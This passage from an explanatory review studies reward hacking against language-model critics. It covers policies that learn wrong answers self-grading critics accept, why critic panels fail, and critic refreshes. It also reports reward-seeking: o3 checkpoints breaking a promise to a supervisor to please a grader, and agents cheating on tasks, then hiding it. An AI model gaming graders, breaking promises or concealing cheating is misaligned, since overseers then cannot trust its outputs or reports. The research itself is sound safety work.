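The size of the reward for wrong traces matters because they compete with correct ones. When the critic accepted only half of the wrong traces containing "python", the policy did not exploit the error and training was close to ideal. When it accepted 80%, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. The critic always accepted correct traces, so they still earned more reward on average. Rad and colleagues' condition still holds in this respect, but a developer has to apply it to each kind of wrong trace separately. A critic is dangerous if it accepts any one kind of wrong trace about as often as it accepts correct traces.

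"Certainly" met the first two conditions but did not conflict with the task, and the result was a plateau instead of a collapse. Lv and colleagues' phrase reward seems similar. Phrases such as "First I need to" tend to accompany careful reasoning, and rewarding them helped until the policy overused them.

Learned critics make systematic errors, so the tolerance of 20%, 30% or 40% found with random errors is not a safe margin for them.

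### False positives or false negatives?

The evidence so far suggests that systematic false positives do more damage than systematic false negatives. In Egashira and colleagues' study, false negatives only delayed learning, because the policy could change its style and still solve the problem. But if a critic rejects every answer in some subject, changing style doesn't help, and the policy gets no signal in that subject.

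Findings conflict on whether random false positives or random false negatives do more damage. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, false positives did slightly more damage at the same J. A 2026 study by Mitsuhashi and others, which Arunkumar and colleagues cite, found false negatives more damaging on grade-school mathematics. Egashira and colleagues found false positives worse for Qwen and false negatives worse for OLMo. Plesner and colleagues tried different rates for the two errors but could not separate their effects, because swapping the rates left the distribution of advantages unchanged in their design.

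The policy's accuracy may explain part of the conflict. Two critics can both have a J of 0.3 when one errs only by rejecting 70% of correct traces and the other errs only by accepting 70% of wrong traces. Under Rad and colleagues' assumptions, with eight traces per group, the critic with false negatives pushes the policy toward correct traces about 25% harder when 13% of traces are correct on average. The critic with false positives has the same advantage when 87% are correct, and the two are equal at 50%. Rad and colleagues' policy started at about 13%, which fits their result. The finding on grade-school mathematics would also fit if that policy already solved most of the problems.

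Arunkumar and colleagues advise developers to prefer a pessimistic critic to a generous one if they must choose. That is reasonable when a policy might exploit a generous critic, but pessimism can also do harm. In their table, the critic that misread 30% of citations was pessimistic, and it left the policy no better than the sufficiency critic did. In mathematics, Huang, Zeng and colleagues gained 2.3 points by recovering correct answers that strict rules had rejected.

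## Wrong answers that persuade the critic

The checkers in those mathematics experiments at least had an answer key. A critic without one has only the question and a proposed solution. It can easily judge plausibility, or how correct the solution looks, but it may have to solve the problem again to judge correctness. Trace E in the cookie problem is plausible because its arithmetic is correct, but it misreads the question and gets the wrong answer.

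Plausible solutions are often correct, so a critic that judges plausibility can do well on ordinary tests. But a policy trained on the critic's verdicts can raise its score just by making wrong answers more plausible.

### A model that grades its own answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect with one language model, Qwen3-4B, as both policy and critic. Researchers call such a loop self-play:

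1. The policy writes four answers, each with a short trace, to each of 128 grade-school word problems.
2. The same model, now acting as critic, scores each answer from 0 to 1 without an answer key. It accepts answers that score at least 0.5.
3. Zhou pairs accepted answers with rejected ones for the same problem and trains the policy to prefer the accepted ones.
4. The updated policy starts again at step 1.

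The held-out check tested whether the policy's answers exactly matched the true answers to 1,319 other problems, which neither the policy nor the critic saw. Zhou also turned off the policy's long reasoning and asked for only a final answer and a trace in a fixed format. This kept accuracy near 20%, leaving many wrong answers that could become more convincing.

Self-play raised the critic's pass rate from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between pass rate and accuracy grew from 51 to 74 percentage points, averaged over three runs. In longer runs of five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy hardly changed.

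Because the policy and the critic were the same model, training might simply have made the critic more lenient. Zhou ruled this out by having the untrained critic grade answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 problems, the untrained critic's false-positive rate still rose from 65% to 89%. With an 8-billion-parameter model in both roles, it rose from 44% to 93%. The number of wrong answers barely changed, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors. They had also become shorter on average, so padding does not explain the result.

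A control experiment kept the algorithm and the data but rewarded exact matches with the true answer instead of the critic's approval. The gap between score and truth moved by less than one percentage point, and accuracy rose by three points. In the same comparison, training on the critic's verdicts had raised the critic's pass rate by 14 points, so the inflation came from the critic's reward. Accuracy stayed flat under that reward, but this is weaker evidence against the critic because even perfect rewards added only three points in such a short run.

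The critic's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, the J in Rad and colleagues' condition, fell from 0.31 to 0.06 as the policy learned which wrong answers the critic accepts. If the critic's errors had been random, the initial J would have been high enough for the policy to improve.

### Why accuracy limits the gap

Let *a* be the policy's accuracy, F the critic's false-positive rate and M its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects. The critic passes a share 1 − M of the correct answers and a share F of the wrong ones, so

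pass rate = *a*(1 − M) + (1 − *a*)F.

Subtracting *a* gives the score–truth gap:

gap = (1 − *a*)F − *a*M.

Before training, accuracy was 20.9%, F was 65.1% and M was about 3.6%. The first term is therefore 51.5 points and the second is 0.8, which gives the observed gap of 51 points. Almost all of the gap comes from wrong answers that the critic accepts.

The gap is largest, at 1 − *a*, when the critic accepts every answer (F = 1 and M = 0). No experiment could violate this bound if accuracy and pass rate are measured on the same answers, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, although Zhou calls the bound falsifiable. A version that uses accuracy from before training could fail, but only if training makes the policy less accurate. How close the gap came to its limit is more informative than whether the bound held.

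| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | False-positive rate after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, short answers, grade-school problems | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| 8B, short answers, grade-school problems | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| 4B, full reasoning, altered grade-school problems | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
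| 4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not reported |

In the third row, the critic still accepts more than half of the wrong answers. The gap is small mainly because there are few wrong answers to accept. A developer who saw only the gap might think the critic is reliable, then get very different results when using it on harder problems.

Benchmark difficulty alone doesn't determine the gap. On hard competition problems, the 4B model with full reasoning was right 63.7% of the time, and the gap before training was 8.6 points. On easier word problems without full reasoning, that gap was 51 points.

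Zhou proposes predicting which settings are most at risk by multiplying the false-positive rate measured before training by 1 − *a*. This works for Llama-3.1-8B, which initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers and showed less inflation. The prediction is less accurate within the Qwen family, where the 8B model had the lowest predicted risk of the four sizes tested, 0.30, but ended with the second-largest gap.

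### A second model family

Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, as both policy and critic. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, and the gap between the two grew from 41 points to between 56 and 63. In the other two runs, the pass rate fell slightly and the false-positive rate did not rise.

The runs differed only in their random seeds, so chance seems to decide whether a policy finds the critic's weakness in a short training run. Two clean runs are therefore not enough to show that a critic is safe. (They might also have failed later, with more training.)

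In the three inflated runs, the answers got longer, and the share cut off by the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. But Qwen's persuasive wrong answers had got shorter, so answer length would not be a reliable warning sign.

### Why more critics did not help

If each critic has its own quirks, other critics should catch the errors that one critic misses. Zhou tested this by having several models grade the 4B policy's answers from before and after self-play. The panel accepted an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B all accepted it.

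| Critic | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Correct answers accepted, before | Correct answers accepted, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 75.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 94.5% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
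| Panel of three families | 43.8% | 55.2% | 74.9% | 63.8% |

Every critic accepted more wrong answers after training, although Qwen3-4B was the only one used in it. The panel was barely stricter than Llama alone. It also rejected over a third of the correct answers, so by the end its approval was little evidence that an answer was correct. About 23% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 20% of all answers. These figures come from the least affected of three runs. Across all three, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training.

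After training, all three critics newly accepted 255 wrong answers. For 117 of these, none of the critics had accepted the policy's earlier answer.

Using the panel's verdict as the reward increased the share of the policy's wrong answers that all three critics accepted, from 41% to 73%. The false-positive rate of Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. The policy's accuracy did not change. By contrast, ensembles of trained reward models can reduce reward hacking but not eliminate it, according to work that Zhou cites.

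Training the Qwen policy against a Llama critic left a 40-point gap, well below the 61 points from self-play on the same sample but still large.

Zhou also varied the wording of the critic's instructions in a separate test on programming problems. A Llama critic picked the best of 16 programs for each problem, and Zhou compared the share of chosen programs that the critic passed with the share that passed hidden tests. The critic underestimated success by 11 percentage points with strict instructions and overestimated it by 72 with lenient ones. Wording between the two might make the average estimate accurate, but this critic was poor at telling right programs from wrong ones under either instruction.

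### Do critics share one idea of plausibility?

Zhou also gives a theoretical reason why panels fail. Zhou assumes that each critic is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it is, and that the critics' verdicts are independent once the level of plausibility is fixed. The chance that they all accept a wrong answer is then at least the product of their separate false-positive rates.

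For example, suppose half of all wrong answers are plausible and each of three critics accepts 90% of those, but only 10% of the rest. Each critic has a false-positive rate of 50%. All three accept (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2, or 36.5%, of wrong answers, compared with 12.5% if their mistakes were unrelated. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, all three accept 72.9%.

Some evidence supports the premise that critics share a single scale of plausibility. After training, the other two critics accepted about 97% of the wrong answers that Llama accepted, compared with 83% if their verdicts had been independent. But critics could also agree because some problems are harder to check than others, whatever the answers look like. During training, the share of correct answers that Llama accepted fell from 75% to 65%. This drop doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only wrong answers, but something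 other than shared plausibility must have affected Llama's verdicts.

The next premise is that making an answer more plausible never makes a critic less likely to accept it. This is almost true by definition for a single critic, but it may not hold for several. If one critic scores short answers higher and another scores long ones higher, a change that raises the first critic's score may lower the second's, and a panel of both could reject wrong answers that either would accept alone.

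Zhou describes the best case for a panel as one where the critics are independent at a fixed level of plausibility, because any further agreement between them would raise the panel's false-positive rate. This is true if the remaining association is positive, but critics with opposite quirks could do better than independent ones. In Zhou's data, all pairwise correlations on wrong answers were positive, between 0.29 and 0.38.

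The most doubtful step in the argument is from this theorem to the claim that panels cannot avoid the problem. Zhou proves that a panel will accept a wrong answer almost every time if every critic's chance of accepting it is close to 100%. This holds for any rule under which an extra vote to accept can't turn an acceptance into a rejection, including majority voting. But Llama's false-positive rate was only 57% after self-play. In the worked example, ten critics each independently reject a tenth of plausible errors, so all ten would accept only 35% of them. A larger panel could therefore help if its members' remaining mistakes differ, though it would also reject more correct answers.

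The argument explains why these panels did much worse than we would expect from their members' individual error rates. It applies only to critics that judge plausibility.

### Answering before judging

Zhou's ordinary instructions already told the critic to solve the problem independently. A stricter version told it to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain, but the critic still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers produced by self-play. What worked was requiring the critic to commit to an answer of its own before it could compare:

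1. The critic sees the problem and the policy's answer.
2. It first writes "My answer:" followed by its own answer.
3. It accepts the policy's answer only if the two match.

The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%. The same procedure with a Llama critic gave 3.5%. Hiding the policy's answer until the critic had finished gave a rate of about 1%, and that version of the critic still accepted 97% of correct answers.

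Zhou concludes that the shown answer had been anchoring the critic, biasing it toward acceptance. That may be right, but the procedure also changes the acceptance rule from a score to an exact match. The length allowed for reasoning may also matter. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary critic could write at most 256 tokens, while the critic that solved the problem first could write 2,048.

The low false-positive rate has a simple explanation. If the policy's answer is wrong, the critic can accept it only by giving the same wrong answer. Therefore

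false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the critic's own accuracy,

where accuracy refers to the problems that the policy got wrong. Zhou's critic solved about 93% of the problems, which gives a ceiling of 7%. The observed rate was lower because two wrong answers often differ.

The 7% bound assumes that the policy's answer does not influence the critic's. The 71.9% under the recompute instruction is far higher, so a critic that solved the problem independently could not have produced it. Zhou uses the excess Δ, here 0.65, to derive a lower bound of 2Δ², or 0.84 nats, on how much information leaks from the policy's answer into the critic's. This second bound assumes that the critic produced an answer and compared it with the policy's, as instructed, which the scores alone do not show.

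The procedure also worked as a reward. In three self-play runs with the policy's answer hidden from the critic, the critic accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. In three runs with the Gemma policy, a Qwen critic solved each problem before judging the policy's answer. Scores did not inflate, and the critic accepted about 0.5% of wrong answers. The procedure prevented score inflation in these runs, but accuracy stayed roughly flat.

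### When the critic cannot solve the problem

The experiment's setup favoured this remedy. Zhou had restricted the policy's reasoning, so it was right only about 20% of the time, while the same model could solve 93% of the problems as a critic. In effect, the critic could write a fairly accurate answer key. A developer training a policy at the limit of its ability would need a critic that can solve problems the policy cannot.

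A critic's overall accuracy can also hide this difficulty. Suppose a policy solves 90% of problems, and the critic solves all of those but only 30% of the rest. The critic's overall accuracy is 93%, as in Zhou's experiment, but its false-positive rate could be up to 70%.

In a test of weaker critics, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, and a critic picked the one it judged best without running any code. When Qwen3-1.7B was also the critic, the gap between its verdicts and the hidden tests grew from 20 points with one program to choose from to 59 points with 16. The share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

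Making this critic solve the problem first increased the gap to 64 points, because most of its own solutions were wrong. With an 8B critic, the same change reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points, and a 14B critic did no better.

The remedy also needs answers that a program can match. Two good essays may not resemble each other, and two correct proofs may use different methods. Zhou suggests that a critic could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but has not tried this. Even when the answer is a number, a solution that reaches the right one through a miracle step would pass.

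### Reasoning critics and human critics

When a task's answers can't be matched against a reference, a developer might use a critic that reasons at length before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared such critics with ones that score immediately. They used a stronger model to judge quality, much as Gao and colleagues had used a gold critic. Policies trained against the immediate critics soon showed the familiar pattern of rising scores and falling quality.

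The stronger model gave very high scores to policies trained against the reasoning critics. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policies had learned to deceive it. The same strategy also deceived another model that served as the critic for a public benchmark. From the scores alone, the experiment would have looked like a success for reasoning critics. A stronger critic is therefore a poor substitute for a held-out check if it judges answers the same way as the critic used in training.

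Zhou cites Wen and others (2024), who found that training on human feedback can also teach language models to mislead their human evaluators.

### Stumbling on an error or aiming at the critic

A policy can learn to exploit its critic without any information about it. By chance, the policy produces an answer that the critic overrates, and training makes similar answers more likely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which a reward model happened to favour mentions of goblins and similar creatures, and the models trained on its scores learned to mention them. This kind of accident, repeated over many updates, would be enough to explain Zhou's results.

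A more capable policy might instead work out what the critic rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this reward-seeking. In one example from late in a model's training, the user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

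Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A coding model may habitually skip difficult tests because training once rewarded this, without ever considering how its work will be scored. A reward-seeker may behave well if it believes that the critic rewards good behaviour. The difference matters when a developer repairs the critic. A policy that has learned one trick loses its advantage once the trick stops working, but a reward-seeker may look for whatever the repaired critic rewards.

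Reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to detect reward-seeking, because the model can act on a belief that it never writes down. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the belief and watched what happened to the behaviour:

1. They wrote realistic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the critic rewards one way of writing Python code while some other authority, such as the model's developer, wants another.
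2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and measured how much more often the first copy used the style in question.

If the documents only made that style more familiar, both copies would use it about equally often, so the difference would be near zero. A large positive difference means the model follows the critic over the other authority.

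The method gave sensible results on models whose leanings the researchers already knew. Three models were trained to please the user, the critic and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and on short Python tasks each showed the largest difference in favour of the authority it was trained to please. For a model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack, the average difference in favour of the critic was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second reward-hacking model changed much less.

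Højmark and colleagues then tested checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The model became more inclined to side with the critic over training, while the influence of other authorities changed comparatively little. One task required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the job. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports how often two checkpoints broke the promise.

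| Checkpoint | Told that the critic rewards finishing the task | Told that the critic rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the critic rewarded honesty, so an honesty test under those conditions would have ranked it higher.

These checkpoints came from one capabilities-focused run and received no safety training, so the figures may not apply to the released o3 or to newer models. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that an internal monitor detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. This is weaker evidence, because awareness of a grader doesn't necessarily affect a model's behavior.

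### Do newer models cheat less?

Results published in December 2026 seem more encouraging. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI safety and security testing company, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% each. The older Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1%.

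Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%, so not every model has a low rate. The estimates are imprecise, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

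The UK government's AI Security Institute reported less reassuring results in July. Every model it tested attempted to cheat. The models often did not mention this in their reasoning, and they did not reliably admit it when asked. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. The best models could still have a low rate of cheating, since the finding is only that every model cheats at least sometimes.

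Low cheating rates are also compatible with reward-seeking, since a model that expects a test to penalise cheating has a reason not to cheat in it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to take a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, whose rates were 57% and 53%.

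This work took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The extra line may also have hinted that the user did not want shortcuts, in which case the model was following the user's wishes and not a critic's. Højmark and colleagues' method could separate these explanations by putting the user's wishes in conflict with the critic's, but their study did not include Fable 5.2. Gray Swan's figures are good evidence that some recent models cheat less in tests, but they don't show why.

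## Retraining the critic on the policy's own output

A critic learns from traces that an earlier policy generated. Training then changes the policy, and the critic has to score traces unlike any it learned from. A refresh retrains the critic on a sample of the policy's current output, so it can learn to reject the wrong answers it has been accepting.

How well this works depends largely on how the sample is labeled. An exact check or a human expert can supply true labels. A language model or the policy itself can supply cheaper ones, but these may repeat the critic's mistakes. Developers can also train the critic against the policy by rewarding it for distinguishing the policy's answers from an expert's.

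### Refitting on executed results

Reddy and Karmakar compared a frozen critic with a refreshed one in their small program-writing task, where running a program reveals its true reward. Each round had four steps:

1. The system sampled 512 programs for a task.
2. The critic picked the 32 that it scored highest.
3. The system ran those 32 and recorded their true rewards.
4. The researchers added the results to the critic's training data and refitted it.

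Retraining the critic on the policy's own output is called settlement. With it, the true reward of the top choice rose from 0.154 to 0.306 over ten rounds. With a frozen critic, it fell from 0.154 to 0.125. In the larger, twelve-round replication, the true reward reached 0.312 with retraining and 0.180 without it when the critic was weak, and 0.358 and 0.272 when the critic was strong.

Other tests of the critics used searches that repeatedly altered a candidate to raise its score. A frozen critic overrated the final candidate by 0.26 to 0.28. Regularly refitting the critic reduced this to between 0 and 0.04, even against a search designed to move to unlabelled programs after each refit. But refitting did not raise true reward for one of the three searches, which compared new candidates with an outdated score and got stuck.

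Settlement uses its labels on the programs the critic scores highest, so it finds overrated ones quickly. In the small task, 150 of these labels helped slightly more than 1,500 labels on random programs. The advantage disappeared on real Python code, where one critic had to cover many different problems. Reddy and Karmakar tested two explanations for this and ruled out both.

In another experiment, they also trained the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on short Python problems for 400 steps, using a simple critic based on surface features of the code. In two of the four runs, they refitted the critic every 25 steps after labelling 10% of the policy's recent programs. The labels came from a language model judge in one run and from running the programs in the other.

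| Source of the reward | Final score | Final true reward | Peak true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen critic | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Critic refitted on a judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Critic refitted on executed results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Execution | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

With the frozen critic, the policy ended up writing useless fragments of about 17 tokens. The judge's labels prevented much of this damage, although they differed from the executed results by 0.32 on average. The same number of labels from execution worked better. However, each row is a single run, and even the policy rewarded by execution finished well below its peak, so over-optimisation may not explain all of the decline in the other three.

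Over 15 refits, the critic's error on newly executed programs had a rank correlation of only 0.06 with the actual gap between its scores and correctness, so it didn't give Reddy and Karmakar the warning of drift they had hoped for.

An attempt to update a language-model judge without retraining it also failed. After the judge was shown a list of its own past errors, its average error rose from 0.35 to 0.40. A small trained model that combined the judge's score with features of the code cut the error to 0.15.

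### Repeated rounds of reinforcement learning

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a new critic in each of four full rounds of reinforcement learning. The tasks were general instructions, not reasoning problems. As in Gao and colleagues' study, the researchers treated a large critic's judgments as correct. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the large critic chose the better of each pair. The researchers trained a much smaller critic on those choices, then trained the policy against it.

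The small critic's scores moved closer to the large critic's with each round of retraining, but most of the benefit came in the first three rounds. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Training each new critic on the data from every round worked best. Training on a sample from all rounds, no bigger than one round's data, worked only slightly better than training on the latest round alone. Pooling the rounds therefore seems to help mainly because it provides more data.

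Retraining the critic did not always correct a policy that had already gone wrong. Restarting the policy from its original state in every round was most reliable. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's output.

### Two kinds of guarantee

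In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) ask how much data a critic needs before anyone can rely on it. The answer depends on whether a developer wants a low error rate on traces from the same source as the training data, or a critic that, on most problems, never accepts a wrong trace, however it was produced.

Low error on a fixed source is fairly cheap. Suppose the developer has a finite list H of candidate critics, one of them perfect, and picks any candidate that judges all *m* labelled traces correctly. A candidate with an error rate above ε passes this test with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*. The chance that any such candidate passes is at most |H| times as large, and it falls below δ once

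*m* ≥ (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / ε.

With 2^20 (about a million) candidates, about 1,700 labelled traces are enough to ensure an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

The guarantee no longer holds once the policy reacts to the critic. If the critic rejects the fifth step of a solution, the policy can keep rewriting that step until a version passes. The new traces come from a different source than the critic's training data, and the critic's feedback caused the change.

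The number of training problems needed to learn a critic that never accepts a wrong trace depends on what the developer knows about correct traces. If each problem has only a few correct traces and the developer has all of them, any departure from them counts as wrong. The number of problems needed then still grows only with log |H|, as long as the set of possible reasoning steps is finite.

If a problem has many correct traces and the developer sees only a random one, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to |H|. In Balcan and colleagues' worst case, the possible traces fall into |H| groups, and every trace is correct except those in one unknown group. Each correct example rules out only its own group as the incorrect one. With a million candidates, even 250,000 examples cannot ensure that a critic accepts half of the correct traces and none of the wrong ones.

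Some problems have structure that reduces the number of examples a critic needs. Suppose there are 20 possible rules of inference and each candidate critic allows a different subset, again giving 2^20 (about a million) candidates. The developer can build a critic that accepts only rules that have appeared in correct example traces. The number of examples it needs grows with the number of rules, not the number of candidates. This critic never accepts a wrong trace, but it rejects correct traces that use a valid rule not yet in the examples.

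Both guarantees assume that one candidate is perfect and that the problems keep coming from the same source. Neither assumption is safe for a neural network trained on imperfect labels.

### Learning while the policy reacts

*Verify to Amplify*, a follow-up by Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), allows traces from any source. The critic judges them one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose, and after each one it learns where the first wrong step was. The theory counts both soundness mistakes, where the critic accepts a wrong step, and completeness mistakes, where it rejects a correct one.

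If both count equally, the critic can follow the majority of the candidates that have not yet made a mistake. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of these candidates drop out, so with a list of 2^20 candidates the critic makes at most 20 mistakes.

A critic that may never accept a wrong step has to reject whenever any remaining candidate would. A false rejection might then eliminate only one candidate, so there could be about a million of them. Allowing a few soundness mistakes helps enormously. With a budget of *k*, the total number of mistakes need not exceed the largest *m* for which

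C(*m*, 0) + C(*m*, 1) + … + C(*m*, *k* + 1) ≤ |H|,

where C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *m*. For 2^20 candidates, a single permitted soundness mistake lowers the limit from about a million to 1,447.

When a critic checks each step, rejecting a correct step often does less harm than accepting a wrong one, as with retrying whole answers. A policy with a 50% chance of getting each step right has about a one-in-a-million chance of completing 20 steps correctly. If it retries each step until the critic accepts one, nearly all of its solutions can be correct. The share of wrong solutions depends on how often the critic accepts wrong steps (soundness mistakes), while rejecting correct steps (completeness mistakes) mainly makes the system give up more often.

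Balcan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to retrain the critic. A critic trained on records of the policy working with a perfect critic will sometimes reject a good step. The policy may then respond with a bad step that never appears in those records, and the critic may accept it. In one constructed example, the rate of wrong solutions after *m* training records is at least of order *d*/*m*, unless the critic also rejects a constant share of correct work. Here *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns the candidate critics can fit. Training the critic on traces that its own decisions produced reduces the rate to about 1/*m*.

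This argument requires true labels throughout. It also says nothing about how a developer would know that a critic needs refreshing.

### How a better policy can make a critic look worse

A critic's measured ability to rank the policy's latest traces can fall just because the policy has improved, as Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*. This complicates the obvious way to decide when to retrain the critic, which is to check how well it ranks those traces and retrain it if the ranking gets worse.

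Suppose a mathematics answer succeeds only if it is in the required format and gives the right number. One critic scores only the format, but the audit compares its scores with overall success, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the critic scores a random successful trace above a random failed one, with ties counting as half.

Let *q* be the share of failed traces that are in the right format and fail only because of the number. A random failed trace is one of these with probability *q* and has the wrong format with probability 1 − *q*. Therefore

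AUC = (1 − *q*) × A_own + *q* × A_cross.

A_own is the AUC when the failed traces all have the wrong format, which is the fault this critic is meant to detect. A_cross is the AUC when the failed traces all have the right format but the wrong number.

A perfect format critic gives 1 to every trace in the right format and 0 to the rest. It always ranks a success above a badly formatted trace, so A_own is 1. It cannot separate a success from a well-formatted failure, so A_cross is ½. Its AUC is then

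(1 − *q*) + *q*/2 = 1 − *q*/2.

The perfect critic still makes no mistakes, but its score falls from 0.95 when 10% of failures have the right format to 0.55, hardly better than guessing, when 90% do.

Cieślak and Łubiński found this effect on grade-school mathematics. As training raised the share of answers in the required format from 42% to 98% and the success rate from 30% to 65%, the format critic's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51. The AUC of an exact format check would have fallen almost as much on the same kind of audit, from 0.92 to 0.52, and the critic still ranked successes above badly formatted answers 99.5% of the time. In a simplified engine-design task, the AUC of a critic that judged only feasibility fell from 0.80 to 0.51.

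A low AUC can also mean that the critic has failed. In another engine test, a generator exploited the critic until it put feasibility at 99.99% when only 1.8% of the designs were feasible. The AUC alone cannot distinguish these cases. At *q* = 0.9, an AUC of 0.55 could come from a perfect A_own of 1 and an A_cross of 0.50, or from an A_own of 0 and an A_cross of 0.61.

The audit can even prefer the worse of two critics. Suppose critic *f* is better at its own job and critic *g* happens to pick up something about the other condition. Let Δ_own be *f*'s lead in A_own and Δ_cross be *g*'s lead in A_cross. The audit prefers *g* whenever

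*q* > Δ_own / (Δ_own + Δ_cross).

In the engine task, an exact feasibility check had an A_own of 1 and an A_cross of 0.5, while a learned critic had 0.966 and 0.519. With these values, the formula predicts that the learned critic will score higher once *q* exceeds 0.64. After training, *q* was 0.97, and the learned critic did score higher in the audit, at 0.532 against 0.515 for the exact check. On the mathematics task, the learned format critic had an A_cross below 0.5, so the exact check stayed ahead, as the formula predicts.

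### The refresh trap

Cieślak and Łubiński next tested what happens when a developer acts on a low reading. Two policies, based on Llama and Phi, designed signal-processing pipelines for heart recordings that had to stay within hardware limits on delay, computation and memory. The critic for those limits was already perfect on the policies' original output. Cieślak and Łubiński then retrained it on the output of the trained policies, which rarely broke the limits any more. The table gives the AUC of two types of critic for detecting violations in the original output.

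| Data used for the refresh | Llama, neural network | Llama, decision trees | Phi, neural network | Phi, decision trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No refresh | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New output, labelled by overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| New output, labelled by hardware limits | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| The same, plus as much old output | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

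Labelling by overall success did the most damage because it trained the critic to predict that success instead of violations of hardware limits. Correct labels usually prevented the damage, but in the Llama case with decision trees, the critic still lost much of its ability to recognize violations because the new data contained so few. Adding old output to the new data supplied the missing violations and prevented the damage in every case.

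The audit would not have revealed the problem. After a refresh on overall success, the audit's reading rose in two of the four cases and fell in the other two. A developer who refreshed this way whenever the reading had dropped by 0.05 would have refreshed in all four cases, although nothing was wrong with any of the critics. Their average AUC for detecting violations would have fallen from 1.000 to 0.719. When the critic screened 16 candidates per task, the share of chosen pipelines that broke a limit would have risen from 14.8% to 17.9%.

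More data does not solve this unless it includes the kind of failure the critic needs to detect. Cieślak and Łubiński trained a critic to detect annoyance in short texts labelled for emotion. With only eight annoyed examples to train on, its AUC was 0.545. Adding 80 random texts raised the AUC to 0.550, while adding 80 annoyed ones raised it to 0.606.

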